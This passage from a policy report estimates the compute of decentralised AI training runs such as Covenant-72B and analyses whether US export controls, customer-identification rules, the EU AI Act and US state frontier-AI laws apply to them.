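| Covenant-72B | September 2025 to February 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.75 × 10²³ | At least 70 IDs; 16.9 contributions merged per round | At least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributor nodes, plus Pluralis' own | Mostly consumer chips among contributors |
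| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 machines, all provisioned for the run | One A100 each |
| Teutonic-I | June to August 2026 | 8.6 billion | Unknown | Unknown | 2,163 duels | Miners' choice |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | – | – |

Covenant-72B is still the largest of these runs whose compute anyone can estimate.

### The distance to the frontier

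In December 2025, Epoch AI found that frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4 used a thousand times as much training compute as decentralised runs. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, while that used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubted that they would. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, but a decentralised project can obtain only a fraction of it, and frontier companies have little reason to contribute because they can build more efficient data centres. To estimate how large a network might become, Epoch AI looked at Folding@home and at Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. These comparisons suggested that runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025.

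Epoch AI concluded that the rapid growth could last another three to six years, but its own figures imply a shorter period. At twentyfold a year, runs grow by a factor of 50 in 16 months and by a factor of 5,000 in under three years. At that rate, growth would reach the ceiling well before decentralised runs caught up.

Epoch AI's estimate of the effective speed of Covenant's network also looks too high. It put the speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The 81 days estimated above imply an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower than those data centres. Epoch AI's figure is close to the rated 8-bit speed of 200 B200 chips, so it may describe the hardware's theoretical speed.

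The known runs of 2026 have also fallen below the trend. At twentyfold annual growth from Covenant-72B, a run would have exceeded 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December. The largest later run in the table with a known token count, Pluralis-8B, used about one-eighteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B. This is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because the trend is based on a handful of projects and one large run could restore it.

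### What happened to Covenant-72B's operator

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a few weeks after its paper came out. According to Gaspar's *State of Bittensor*, a report from the trading firm FalconX, the company had been running three subnets and sold all its tokens in them. The tokens' prices fell by as much as 40% almost immediately.

The way Bittensor distributes emissions matters to the argument over them between Sam Dare and Jacob Steeves. Since November 2025, a subnet's share has depended on how much money holders move into and out of its token. Steeves wrote that he had only sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, because they weren't running, and that this affected emissions just as anybody's sale would. He added that he had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. A large holder can reduce a subnet's funding by selling its tokens, without any special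 power over the software, so both men's accounts could be partly true.

The Block pointed out that he did not respond to Dare's broader charge that he controls the network. Gaspar thinks many of the allegations have been dispelled, but discloses that he stands to benefit from greater interest in Bittensor.

The subnet continued without its operator. Within four days, Steeves had rebuilt it as Teutonic and announced plans for a trillion-parameter model, according to The TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. Bittensor also introduced a mechanism for subnet owners to lock up their tokens as a sign of commitment. TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* reports one participant's worry that disgruntled miners could use this mechanism to remove an owner.

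In the statement reported by The Block, Dare said Covenant would continue its work elsewhere. Gaspar thought it might struggle to take its contributors along because they were potentially anonymous. Covenant-72B remains available under an open licence. A regulator with questions about how it was made would now have to find the company, which no longer runs the subnet.

### The people behind the keys

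The best clue to who contributed to Covenant-72B is the hardware. A server with eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent in mid-2026, according to Cruz, who concluded that "almost no one can join". Cruz was promoting a rival design, but his conclusion is consistent with the costs. At that rate, holding one place for 81 days would have cost about $97,000, and the 16.9 places that counted in an average round would have cost about $1.6 million together. The contributors were almost certainly using data-centre machines, rented or their own, and many were probably companies or well-funded individuals.

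Pluralis attracted a more varied group, which it describes as a mix of home computers, machines from the major cloud providers and small operators who rent out chips through online marketplaces. Many participants in Node0 had connections slower than 100 megabits per second, which fits home internet much better than a data centre.

Very few people are publicly named, and most of them are organisers. Dare and Steeves argued under their own names, and the page for Teutonic-I credits Steeves and three colleagues. Lidin and colleagues don't name any of the contributors who supplied Covenant-72B's chips.

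Lidin and colleagues counted 70 IDs and call this a lower bound on the number of distinct participants, because several keys can hold the same ID in turn. It is a lower bound on the number of keys, but one person can hold several keys and a group can share one, so the number of people or companies may have been smaller or larger than 70.

Gauntlet's defence against cheating doesn't establish whether different keys belong to different people either. It assigns each key its own portion of the training text and checks whether the key's work improves the model more on that portion than on other text. Someone who registers five keys and uploads the same work under each should fail, but someone who owns five servers and trains honestly on all five portions will pass under all five keys.

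## Whether customer-identification and export rules reach these networks

Whoever contributed to Covenant-72B bought or rented chips from someone, probably a company that can be identified. Regulators could work through such companies using know-your-customer (KYC) rules and export controls. Export controls restrict where advanced chips may go and, since 19 November 2026, whom a foreign data centre may serve with them. Most of this law is American, but it also applies to US technology abroad.

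### Why renting out a chip was not an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control goods, software and technology, including advanced chips. According to the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, someone whose item and activity both fall outside the regulations has no obligations under them.

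In January 2009, the Bureau issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or a cloud was outside the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains that the Bureau also didn't count it as an export when a foreigner used a program on an American server without being able to download it. Until November 2026, then, a data centre in Malaysia could generally rent H100s to a Chinese company that couldn't have bought them without a licence.

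The Bureau's 2009 opinion on grid computing fits a training network quite well, because grid computing also pools machines that often have different owners. A contributor in Ohio who joins a run keeps the chips there and sends out only pseudo-gradients. Under the opinion, supplying that computation to a foreign coordinator is not in itself an export.

However, a training network does send its software and copies of its model across borders, because contributors download both. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It applied to unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B took. The government never enforced the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule deleted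 the entry for model weights.

### Plans to identify cloud customers

Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, aimed at hackers who rented American servers, directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The records it lists for companies to keep include the customer's name, address, email, IP addresses and means of payment, expressly including cryptocurrency wallet addresses. A cloud company would hold both a contributor's legal name and wallet address if the contributor paid for a rented server from the wallet that collected their training rewards, but only the name if they paid by credit card.

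In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out the order. It defined a provider as any US person offering "infrastructure as a service", which means processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. A customer was a person or organisation that contracted with a provider for an account. Providers would have had to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

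The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had not issued a final rule by the middle of 2025. The next administration also revoked the October 2023 executive order on which the requirement to report AI training was originally based. Unless the department has finalised the proposal since then, cloud companies have no duties under it. Its definitions are still useful as the most detailed American attempt to decide who would have to identify whom.

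Since 2022, a binding rule from India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required data centres and cloud companies to record their customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, the IP addresses they use and their purpose in hiring the service. Companies must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. Like the American proposal, the rule makes the seller identify the buyer, but it covers domestic as well as foreign customers.

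### How export controls came to cover remote access

The export controls moved towards cloud computing in several steps. In May 2025, when the Bureau announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also gave exporters a list of red flags, such as a buyer who can't show that its data centre has enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered. In a separate statement, the Bureau warned that exporters could need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew the chips would be used to train models for Chinese customers for purposes related to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered support from Americans, even if they exported nothing. The contributor in Ohio could therefore need a licence after all, but only if they knowingly helped with such a project.

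In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made KYC checks one of the binding conditions for exporting certain chips to China. The recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list any remote users located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela or Cuba, and any whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of those places. These duties come with a particular kind of export licence, so a cloud company that bought its chips in some other way doesn't have them.

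Later guidance confirmed that companies headquartered in China needed a licence for advanced chips even when their data centres were elsewhere. But as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported, data centres did not have to stop using chips they already held.

The November 2026 rule goes much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre that will supply a large volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, "to or for" certain entities. The new section 744.24 of the regulations sets the volume at more than 12,000,000 TPP. The rule applies to entities whose own headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters are in Macau or Country Group D:5, a list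 of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China.

The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold after it has received its chips. Its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer then needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a holder of chips who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

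A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. A contributor in Singapore who wants to buy a B200 server may therefore face questions before it ships, whatever its intended use.

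The rule is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while the Bureau takes comments until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. ("Super intelligence" is the current US government term for AI.) Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule for the Bureau.

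The licence requirement still applies to the chips. The Bureau has not declared that selling computing time is an export, and Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old opinions without entirely overturning them. A domestic sale isn't an export, and a "transfer (in-country)" in these regulations means a change of user or use within a foreign country. The rule's summary also refers to "overseas data centers". So the most natural reading is that American contributors using chips that never left the country are outside section 744.24, even if the training run benefits a Chinese company.

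A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024 that did not become law, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2025. Under such a law, the department would not need to find that a chip had been exported or transferred, but it would still have to decide whether a contributor who runs a network's software on its own machine is giving anyone "remote access".

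### Who would have to identify whom

The Commerce Department wrote its 2024 definitions for ordinary cloud companies, so applying them to a training network takes some interpretation. Whether they cover a network depends mainly on who sells computing power to whom.

A contributor to Covenant-72B supplied compute and received tokens for it. If this was a sale, the buyer was the coordinator or the network. A customer-identification rule would then require the contributor to identify the coordinator, who is usually the better known of the two, and would not identify the contributor. Even this duty probably would not have applied, because infrastructure as a service lets customers run software of their choice, and contributors to Subnet 3 did not offer that. They installed the training software themselves and could rewrite it, and nobody at Covenant AI could log in to their machines and start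 a different job.

The answer changes on a network where contributors rent out whole machines, such as the marketplace for computing power in Bittensor's guide. A renter there can probably run any software. Under the proposal, each American miner could then have been a provider with a duty to check foreign customers, who might also be known only by wallet addresses. Hundreds of individual miners seem unlikely to carry out identity checks, although the proposal's definition of a provider was broad enough to include them.

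The coordinator buys compute from contributors. A KYC rule for sellers does not require buyers to identify their suppliers, which is the main reason such rules fit training networks so poorly. A coordinator that keeps an allowlist may know its contributors' names, but only because it chose to collect them. The coordinator would take on a KYC duty only if it sold computing power itself, for instance by renting the pooled machines to other developers.

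Contributors who rent their machines, by contrast, are ordinary customers of a cloud company, so a KYC duty clearly covers them. Under the 2024 proposal, an American cloud company would have had to verify the identity of a contributor from Brazil, but only establish that an American contributor was American. In India, the cloud company must record both contributors.

The company would still know little about the training run. It could see that a customer had rented eight B200s for three months, and perhaps that the machine was exchanging data with storage buckets at Cloudflare. It wouldn't automatically know the customer's hotkey or see the rest of the run, so the run probably wouldn't have appeared in the proposed reports on large AI models.

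Contributors who own their machines have no cloud company to identify them. None of these American rules requires anyone to identify a person in Texas who buys a gaming computer from a local shop and joins a Pluralis run. An exporter shipping a B200 server to Singapore, however, needs a licence and has to know who the buyer is. The government may then know where the chips went, but not which wallet address later earned money with them.

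### The threshold in chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the US chip controls a year after they first appeared. The controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip has different speeds at different bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

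Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, without the shortcuts that skip zeros in the data. That gives

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

To get an aggregate figure for a licence application, an exporter adds up the TPP of each chip, according to the version of the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026. If the November rule uses the same method, the threshold corresponds to

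12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

The B200 reaches about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 36,000. It takes 334 of them to pass the threshold, or 42 of the eight-chip servers that Covenant-72B contributors were expected to have.

In an average round, 24.4 contributors to Covenant-72B were using their chips, including those whose work was not merged. With eight B200s each, their combined hardware comes to

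24.4 × 8 × 36,000 ≈ 7.0 million TPP,

or 59% of the threshold. This is a minimum, because contributors could have more than eight chips. If the average contributor had 14, the run would have passed the threshold.

| Hardware | Number of chips | TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 at its peak | 112 H100s | 1.8 million | 15% |
| Node0, if all its chips were RTX 3090s running at once | 1,700 | 3.9 million | 32% |
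| Covenant-72B, contributors whose work was merged | 135 B200s | 4.9 million | 41% |
| Covenant-72B, all who submitted work | 195 B200s | 7.0 million | 59% |
| Covenant-72B, if all 70 IDs had been active at once | 560 B200s | 20.2 million | 168% |

The last row is hypothetical, because contributors came and went over five months. Still, it shows that the network would not have needed many more participants to cross the threshold. Forty-two contributors running eight B200s each at the same time would have been enough.

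TPP measures the speed of the hardware, and the threshold doesn't limit how long the hardware can run. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If a training run gets 40% of that speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster, it performs about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day. At that rate, Covenant-72B's 4.75 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 18 days.

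A Chinese company could therefore stay just below the threshold at one foreign data centre and train a model of that size in less than three weeks, whereas Covenant's contributors needed at least 81 days. In a little over a year, it could pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the European compute threshold. It may have to use less compute if the data centre has other Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's limit as applying to compute supplied to "companies", which suggests adding their use together, while Wiley Rein refers to "an entity". On either reading, a company that wanted to avoid the rule would currently get little from a wallet-based network that it could not get faster by renting openly.

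### Home computers and "linked data centers"

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers". If it applied only to single data centres, no run described so far would come close to it, because each contributor's machines would count separately. One server with eight B200s has a TPP of 288,000, which is 2.4% of the threshold.

Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Digital links are enough, so the buildings don't have to be near each other or share a private cable. A training network has some of these features, since its contributors keep copies of the same model and divide the training text among themselves.

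But only the contributors were linked, not the data centres. If two contributors rent servers from different cloud companies, those companies don't share customers, storage or spare capacity, and they may not know of each other's involvement. A definition that joined data centres whenever their tenants worked together would cover almost any two facilities on the internet. It would also make a cloud company's obligations depend on what strangers in other countries were doing. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether their own sites might count together, which fits a definition aimed at one company's network of data centres.

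There is also a case for the opposite reading. The definition, as Morrison Foerster describes it, does not require common ownership. The rule is meant to keep large amounts of computing power from Chinese companies, which would gain just as much from chips with twenty owners as from chips with one. If a Chinese developer spread a training run over twenty small cloud companies to stay under the limit, the Bureau would have good reason to treat those companies as linked. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of aggregation as important subjects for public comment, so the Bureau may yet clarify them.

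Home computers are an easier case. A bedroom with a gaming computer is not a data centre in any ordinary sense, and the owner does not run a facility that serves customers. Many gaming chips are also exempt from the controls. Under the 2023 version of the list, the exemption covers chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres and have a TPP below 4,800. An RTX 3090 has a TPP of about 2,300. The 1,700 consumer chips of Node0 would therefore probably not count towards the threshold, even though their combined TPP is about a third of it. The newer RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, which is above the exemption's limit, so a network of the most powerful gaming computers could not rely on the exemption.

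### When the beneficiary is a wallet

Section 744.24 concerns who receives computing power, so a contributor's identity matters less than one might expect. If a company in Shenzhen joins an American developer's run under a hotkey and contributes eight B200s, it is supplying compute to the run. Somebody may have broken the older controls by getting the chips to the company without a licence, but the company's participation does not by itself turn the American run into computing power "for" a Chinese entity.

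Access to computing power normally means being able to decide what the chips calculate, or at least having them calculate something on one's behalf, not just receiving the result. One could argue that a contributor still gets "indirect access" to the other contributors' chips, because it ends every round with an updated copy of the model, which incorporates the others' work. A company that put in eight chips would come away with the product of almost two hundred. But if receiving the result were enough, anyone who downloaded Covenant-72B, which is free to the public, would have had access to the computing power that trained it. The rule would then cover foreign data centres that trained openly published models for any customer, because Chinese companies can download those too.

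The rule is much more relevant if the Chinese company is the coordinator. It could register a Bittensor subnet under a coldkey, write the scoring code and let contributors in other countries train its model. Those contributors would fairly plainly be working "for" the company, since it chose the task and got the model it wanted. The words "to or for" seem to fit a case like this, where the beneficiary never logs in to a machine.

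An official would then have to show that the coldkey belonged to an entity headquartered in a listed country, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A wallet address has no headquarters, and neither does an individual in Shanghai or a loose group of developers who have never set up a company. The January 2026 rule can cover individuals because it applies to remote users "located in" the listed countries as well as those with parent companies there. Section 744.24 is framed in terms of headquarters and parent companies, so a private person in China who ran a large training subnet would probably fall outside it unless officials could show that the person was acting for a company.

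A network can also have several plausible beneficiaries, because people who hold a subnet's token may profit along with its owner if the model succeeds. If a Chinese investment company held 10% of the tokens, few lawyers would say the run was for that company. The answer could be different if it held nearly all of them and had asked for the model. The Bureau expects data centres to look into their customers' "direct or indirect ownership or control", but owning a token does not necessarily mean owning a company, so the rule's test of an ultimate parent is little help with token holders.

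### What a supplier has to know

A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 only if, at the time of the transaction, it has "knowledge" of how the chips will be used. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of them. The Bureau has long advised exporters that they may generally rely on what customers tell them if there are no red flags, but must look into any that appear.

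For an ordinary cloud sale, the November rule is stricter in practice. It calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks on who owns or controls them. A data centre that rented 400 B200s for cryptocurrency to a company with no known owner would have trouble convincing the Bureau that it had done enough.

In a training network, the cloud companies and the contributors may each have little of the relevant knowledge. Suppose 50 contributors in Europe each rent a server with eight B200s to work for the Chinese company with its own subnet. Together the servers have 14.4 million TPP, which is over the threshold if their data centres count as linked. The cloud companies know the contributors' names and find no Chinese owners. The contributors know the subnet's number and code but may not know who owns the coldkey. The Chinese company knows all the relevant facts, but it has not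 shipped chips or operated a data centre, so it is not clearly the party that needs the licence.

Such a run could therefore be exactly what the rule was meant to prevent without anyone who supplied the chips having the required knowledge. This would change if the company used its own name. Contributors could hardly claim ignorance if the subnet's website gave an address in Shenzhen, and nor could cloud companies after a public warning from the Bureau. The gap is widest when the coordinator is pseudonymous, and an identifiable coordinator narrows it even if all the contributors remain unknown.

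A cloud company could try to close the gap by asking customers what they use its servers for, as Indian cloud companies already must. A contributor could truthfully answer that the server was training a model for a network whose owner they couldn't name. That answer might be a red flag, in which case the company would have to investigate or turn the customer away.

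## Whether reporting rules for model developers reach these networks

Reporting rules for developers should work better for training networks than customer checks do, as long as somebody counts as the developer. The European Union's AI Act sets a much lower compute threshold than the American state laws, and two completed training runs have already exceeded it.

### The European thresholds

The AI Act puts duties on whoever places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. It defines these models by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. This is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb that a model normally counts if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court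 of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Covenant-72B took almost five times the threshold for computation and Nous Research's Consilience almost three times, so both would normally count as general-purpose models. The Commission's consultation draft had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, which INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B would also have exceeded. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples, trained by non-commercial groups for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

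The 10²³ figure is "not an absolute rule", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A model above it that can't do a wide range of tasks is not a general-purpose model. Nous Research could argue this about Consilience, since the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on exam questions. A capable model below the figure can still count as one. Nobody can calculate the compute behind Teutonic-I, but it outscored Covenant-72B on average, so its developer could hardly argue that it lacks general abilities.

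The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. The Act assumes that developers allocate their computing power in advance, so the duty to notify can arise before training starts.

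The coordinator of a permissionless run can't allocate computing power that strangers may or may not bring. Fewer contributors than planned turned up for Covenant-72B, and a more popular run could pass a threshold that its coordinator hadn't expected to reach. The Commission does expect providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their total. A notification must then give that total to two significant figures and explain any approximations. The organisers of the Gauntlet run knew its size only to within a factor of two, so they would have struggled to give even one significant figure.

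### Who the provider is when hundreds of keys contribute

The Act defines a provider as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The provider can be based anywhere and can give the model away, as long as it supplies the model as part of a commercial activity. When several parties develop a model for a collaborative or consortium, the European Commission says that "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider". It adds that the collaborative or consortium itself might be the provider, and that officials must assess each case separately.

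This fits most of the completed runs fairly well. Covenant AI set up the training of Covenant-72B and released the model under its own name, so it is the obvious provider even though outside participants did nearly all the computation. A foundation that did the same would be in the same position. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor probably makes no difference, because the duties come from having placed the model on the market and don't depend on still running the subnet.

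The holders of a subnet's token are harder to classify. If they voted to commission a model and released it under the network's name, they might be the "other body" in the definition, or the consortium itself. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that the choice between coordinator and consortium depends partly on contractual arrangements. A permissionless network may have no contracts, only code that its members chose to run. Financial regulators have had to decide whether token holders who vote together are liable as a group, but the Commission's examples don't mention token holders.

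An individual contributor is unlikely to be a provider, because someone who lends eight B200s does part of the development but doesn't normally release the result. But contributors to a network like Subnet 3 hold complete copies of the model, and one of them could upload a copy under a new name before anybody else published it. That person would have helped to develop the model and placed it on the market, which comes close to the definition of a provider. The website that hosts the file would not become the provider, because the Commission treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider.

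A training run with no company behind it may therefore still have a provider in law, but one whose identity nobody knows. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative and can fine a provider that failed to notify it, but neither power helps it identify or contact an unknown provider.

Responsibility can also pass to a company that uses the model. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds it into a product for the European market becomes the provider. Without such an exclusion, the developer remains the provider. A pseudonymous coordinator could therefore shift the duties to businesses that regulators can find by adding one sentence to the licence, but would otherwise keep the duties and might never perform them. The Commission probably did not intend this odd result.

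### A model with two hundred modifiers

Subnet 3's later contest is also hard to classify, because its miners kept modifying one another's models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who independently modifies another provider's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A server with eight B200s, running at 40% of its 16-bit speed, would take about 53 days to reach that threshold. The contest had 203 changes of champion in three months, so probably few miners came close.

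In principle, a chain of modifiers could exploit this rule. If each adds just under a third to the compute so far, the total grows by a factor of almost 4/3 each time. The number of modifications needed to get from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP is

log(100) / log(4/3) ≈ 16.01,

which means 17 in practice. The final model would have taken more computation than the systemic-risk threshold, but no modifier would have crossed the one-third line.

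The Commission has two good replies. It could measure every modification against the first model in the chain, and later modifiers would soon exceed the one-third threshold. It could also decide that the modifiers were working for whoever ran the contest, since the guidelines treat further development on a provider's behalf as part of the same model's lifecycle, however many steps it takes. The second reply seems right for Teutonic-I, whose miners followed the contest's rules to earn its rewards, but it would be less convincing for 17 strangers who each downloaded an open model and improved it for their own reasons.

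### What an open licence changes

Covenant-72B is available under an open licence, and the AI Act exempts open models from some duties. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The provider then doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. A provider outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint an EU representative. The exemptions don't apply if the model poses a systemic risk.

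The representative matters most for wallet-based networks, because it would give officials a named person or company in Europe to contact. The developer of an openly licensed model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to appoint one, because the requirement applies to such models only once they are large enough to count as a systemic risk.

The developer also loses the exemption by making money from the model in certain ways. The European Commission's examples include charging businesses while academics use the model for free, and offering it only on a website with paid advertisements. A network's token doesn't clearly match these examples. Its price may rise if the model does well, but nobody has to buy the token to download Covenant-72B, so the exemption probably still applies. A network that kept the weights private and required users to spend its token to run the model would fail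 both the condition on releasing weights and the condition on making money.

Even with the exemption, open models need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The coordinator can write both when a run uses a common dataset. In the Teutonic contest, miners chose their own data, so an honest summary would have to combine information from everyone who contributed to the final champion, some of whom the organisers may know only as hotkeys. The summary may therefore be the duty that such a network is least able to perform.

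### California, New York and the lapsed federal rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the higher European threshold and about 210 times what was used to train Covenant-72B. It targets disasters, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

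The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the law's definition of a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A contributor who supplied a two-hundredth of a run's computing power would have used only that share, so the law seems to leave out ordinary contributors. A coordinator that started the run fits the definition much better. A developer that rents a data centre also uses other people's chips and is still considered the developer, which weakens any argument by the coordinator that the contributors were the ones who used the computing power.

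Whether SB 53 applies to a training network then depends on who counts as a "person". Californian law ordinarily uses the word for companies as well as people, which covers a founding company and probably a foundation. SB 1047, an earlier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included any "group of persons acting in concert". That phrase describes a training network well, since its members share one task and combine their results every few minutes. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no such phrase. A prosecutor could still argue that a network with no legal form is an association, but would first have to show that its members had agreed on something more than running the same software.

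Even a network that passed 10²⁶ operations would probably avoid SB 53's most demanding duties. According to the National Law Review, these apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators raised this figure from $100 million to address opposition to the bill. A revenue test makes sense for companies, which need money to buy computing power, but a network can get the same computing power by issuing tokens, and its coordinator may record very little revenue.

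New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

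The version that New York's legislature first passed set a threshold based on spending instead of revenue. It covered a "person" who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. At mid-2026 prices, renting the chips of everyone submitting work to Covenant-72B would have cost about $2.4 million in total, far below that threshold. A spending test would be hard to apply even to a much larger network, because the contributors pay for their own machines and no single person spends the $100 million.

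Until January 2025, Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with who held the weights and how well the models did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10²³. A biological model trained with as many operations as Covenant-72B would have exceeded that threshold almost fivefold. However, the order referred to companies, so a network without one would have had a good argument that the duty to report models didn't apply.

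The same order required owners of large computing clusters, expressly including individuals, to report them. The duty applied only to clusters in a single data centre, with very fast internal connections and a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The chips active in an average round of Covenant-72B had less than 1% of that capacity, even at their rated 8-bit speed, and they were not in one building. Both duties lapsed when President Trump revoked the order.

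### The completed runs against the thresholds

The table below compares the runs with the thresholds now in force. The last column assumes each developer has released its model in the EU under a licence that meets the Commission's conditions.

| Run | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10²³ (EU, general-purpose) | Share of 10²⁵ (EU, systemic risk) | Share of 10²⁶ (California) | Likely developer | Duties today |
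|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.75 × 10²³ | 475% | 4.8% | 0.48% | Covenant AI | EU copyright policy and data summary |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | 290% | 2.9% | 0.29% | Nous Research | The same, unless the model is too weak to count as general-purpose |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 60% | 0.6% | 0.06% | Prime Intellect | Probably none |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 26% | 0.26% | 0.03% | Pluralis | Probably none |
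| Pluralis-13B | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 4.9% | 0.05% | Under 0.01% | Pluralis | Probably none |
| Node0 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1.6% | 0.02% | Under 0.01% | Pluralis | Probably none |
| Gauntlet run | 0.7–1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.7–1.4% | About 0.01% | Under 0.01% | The Templar team | Probably none |
| Orion-100B | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.7% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Macrocosmos | Probably none |
| Teutonic-I | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The contest's organisers | Probably the same EU duties, because of its abilities |

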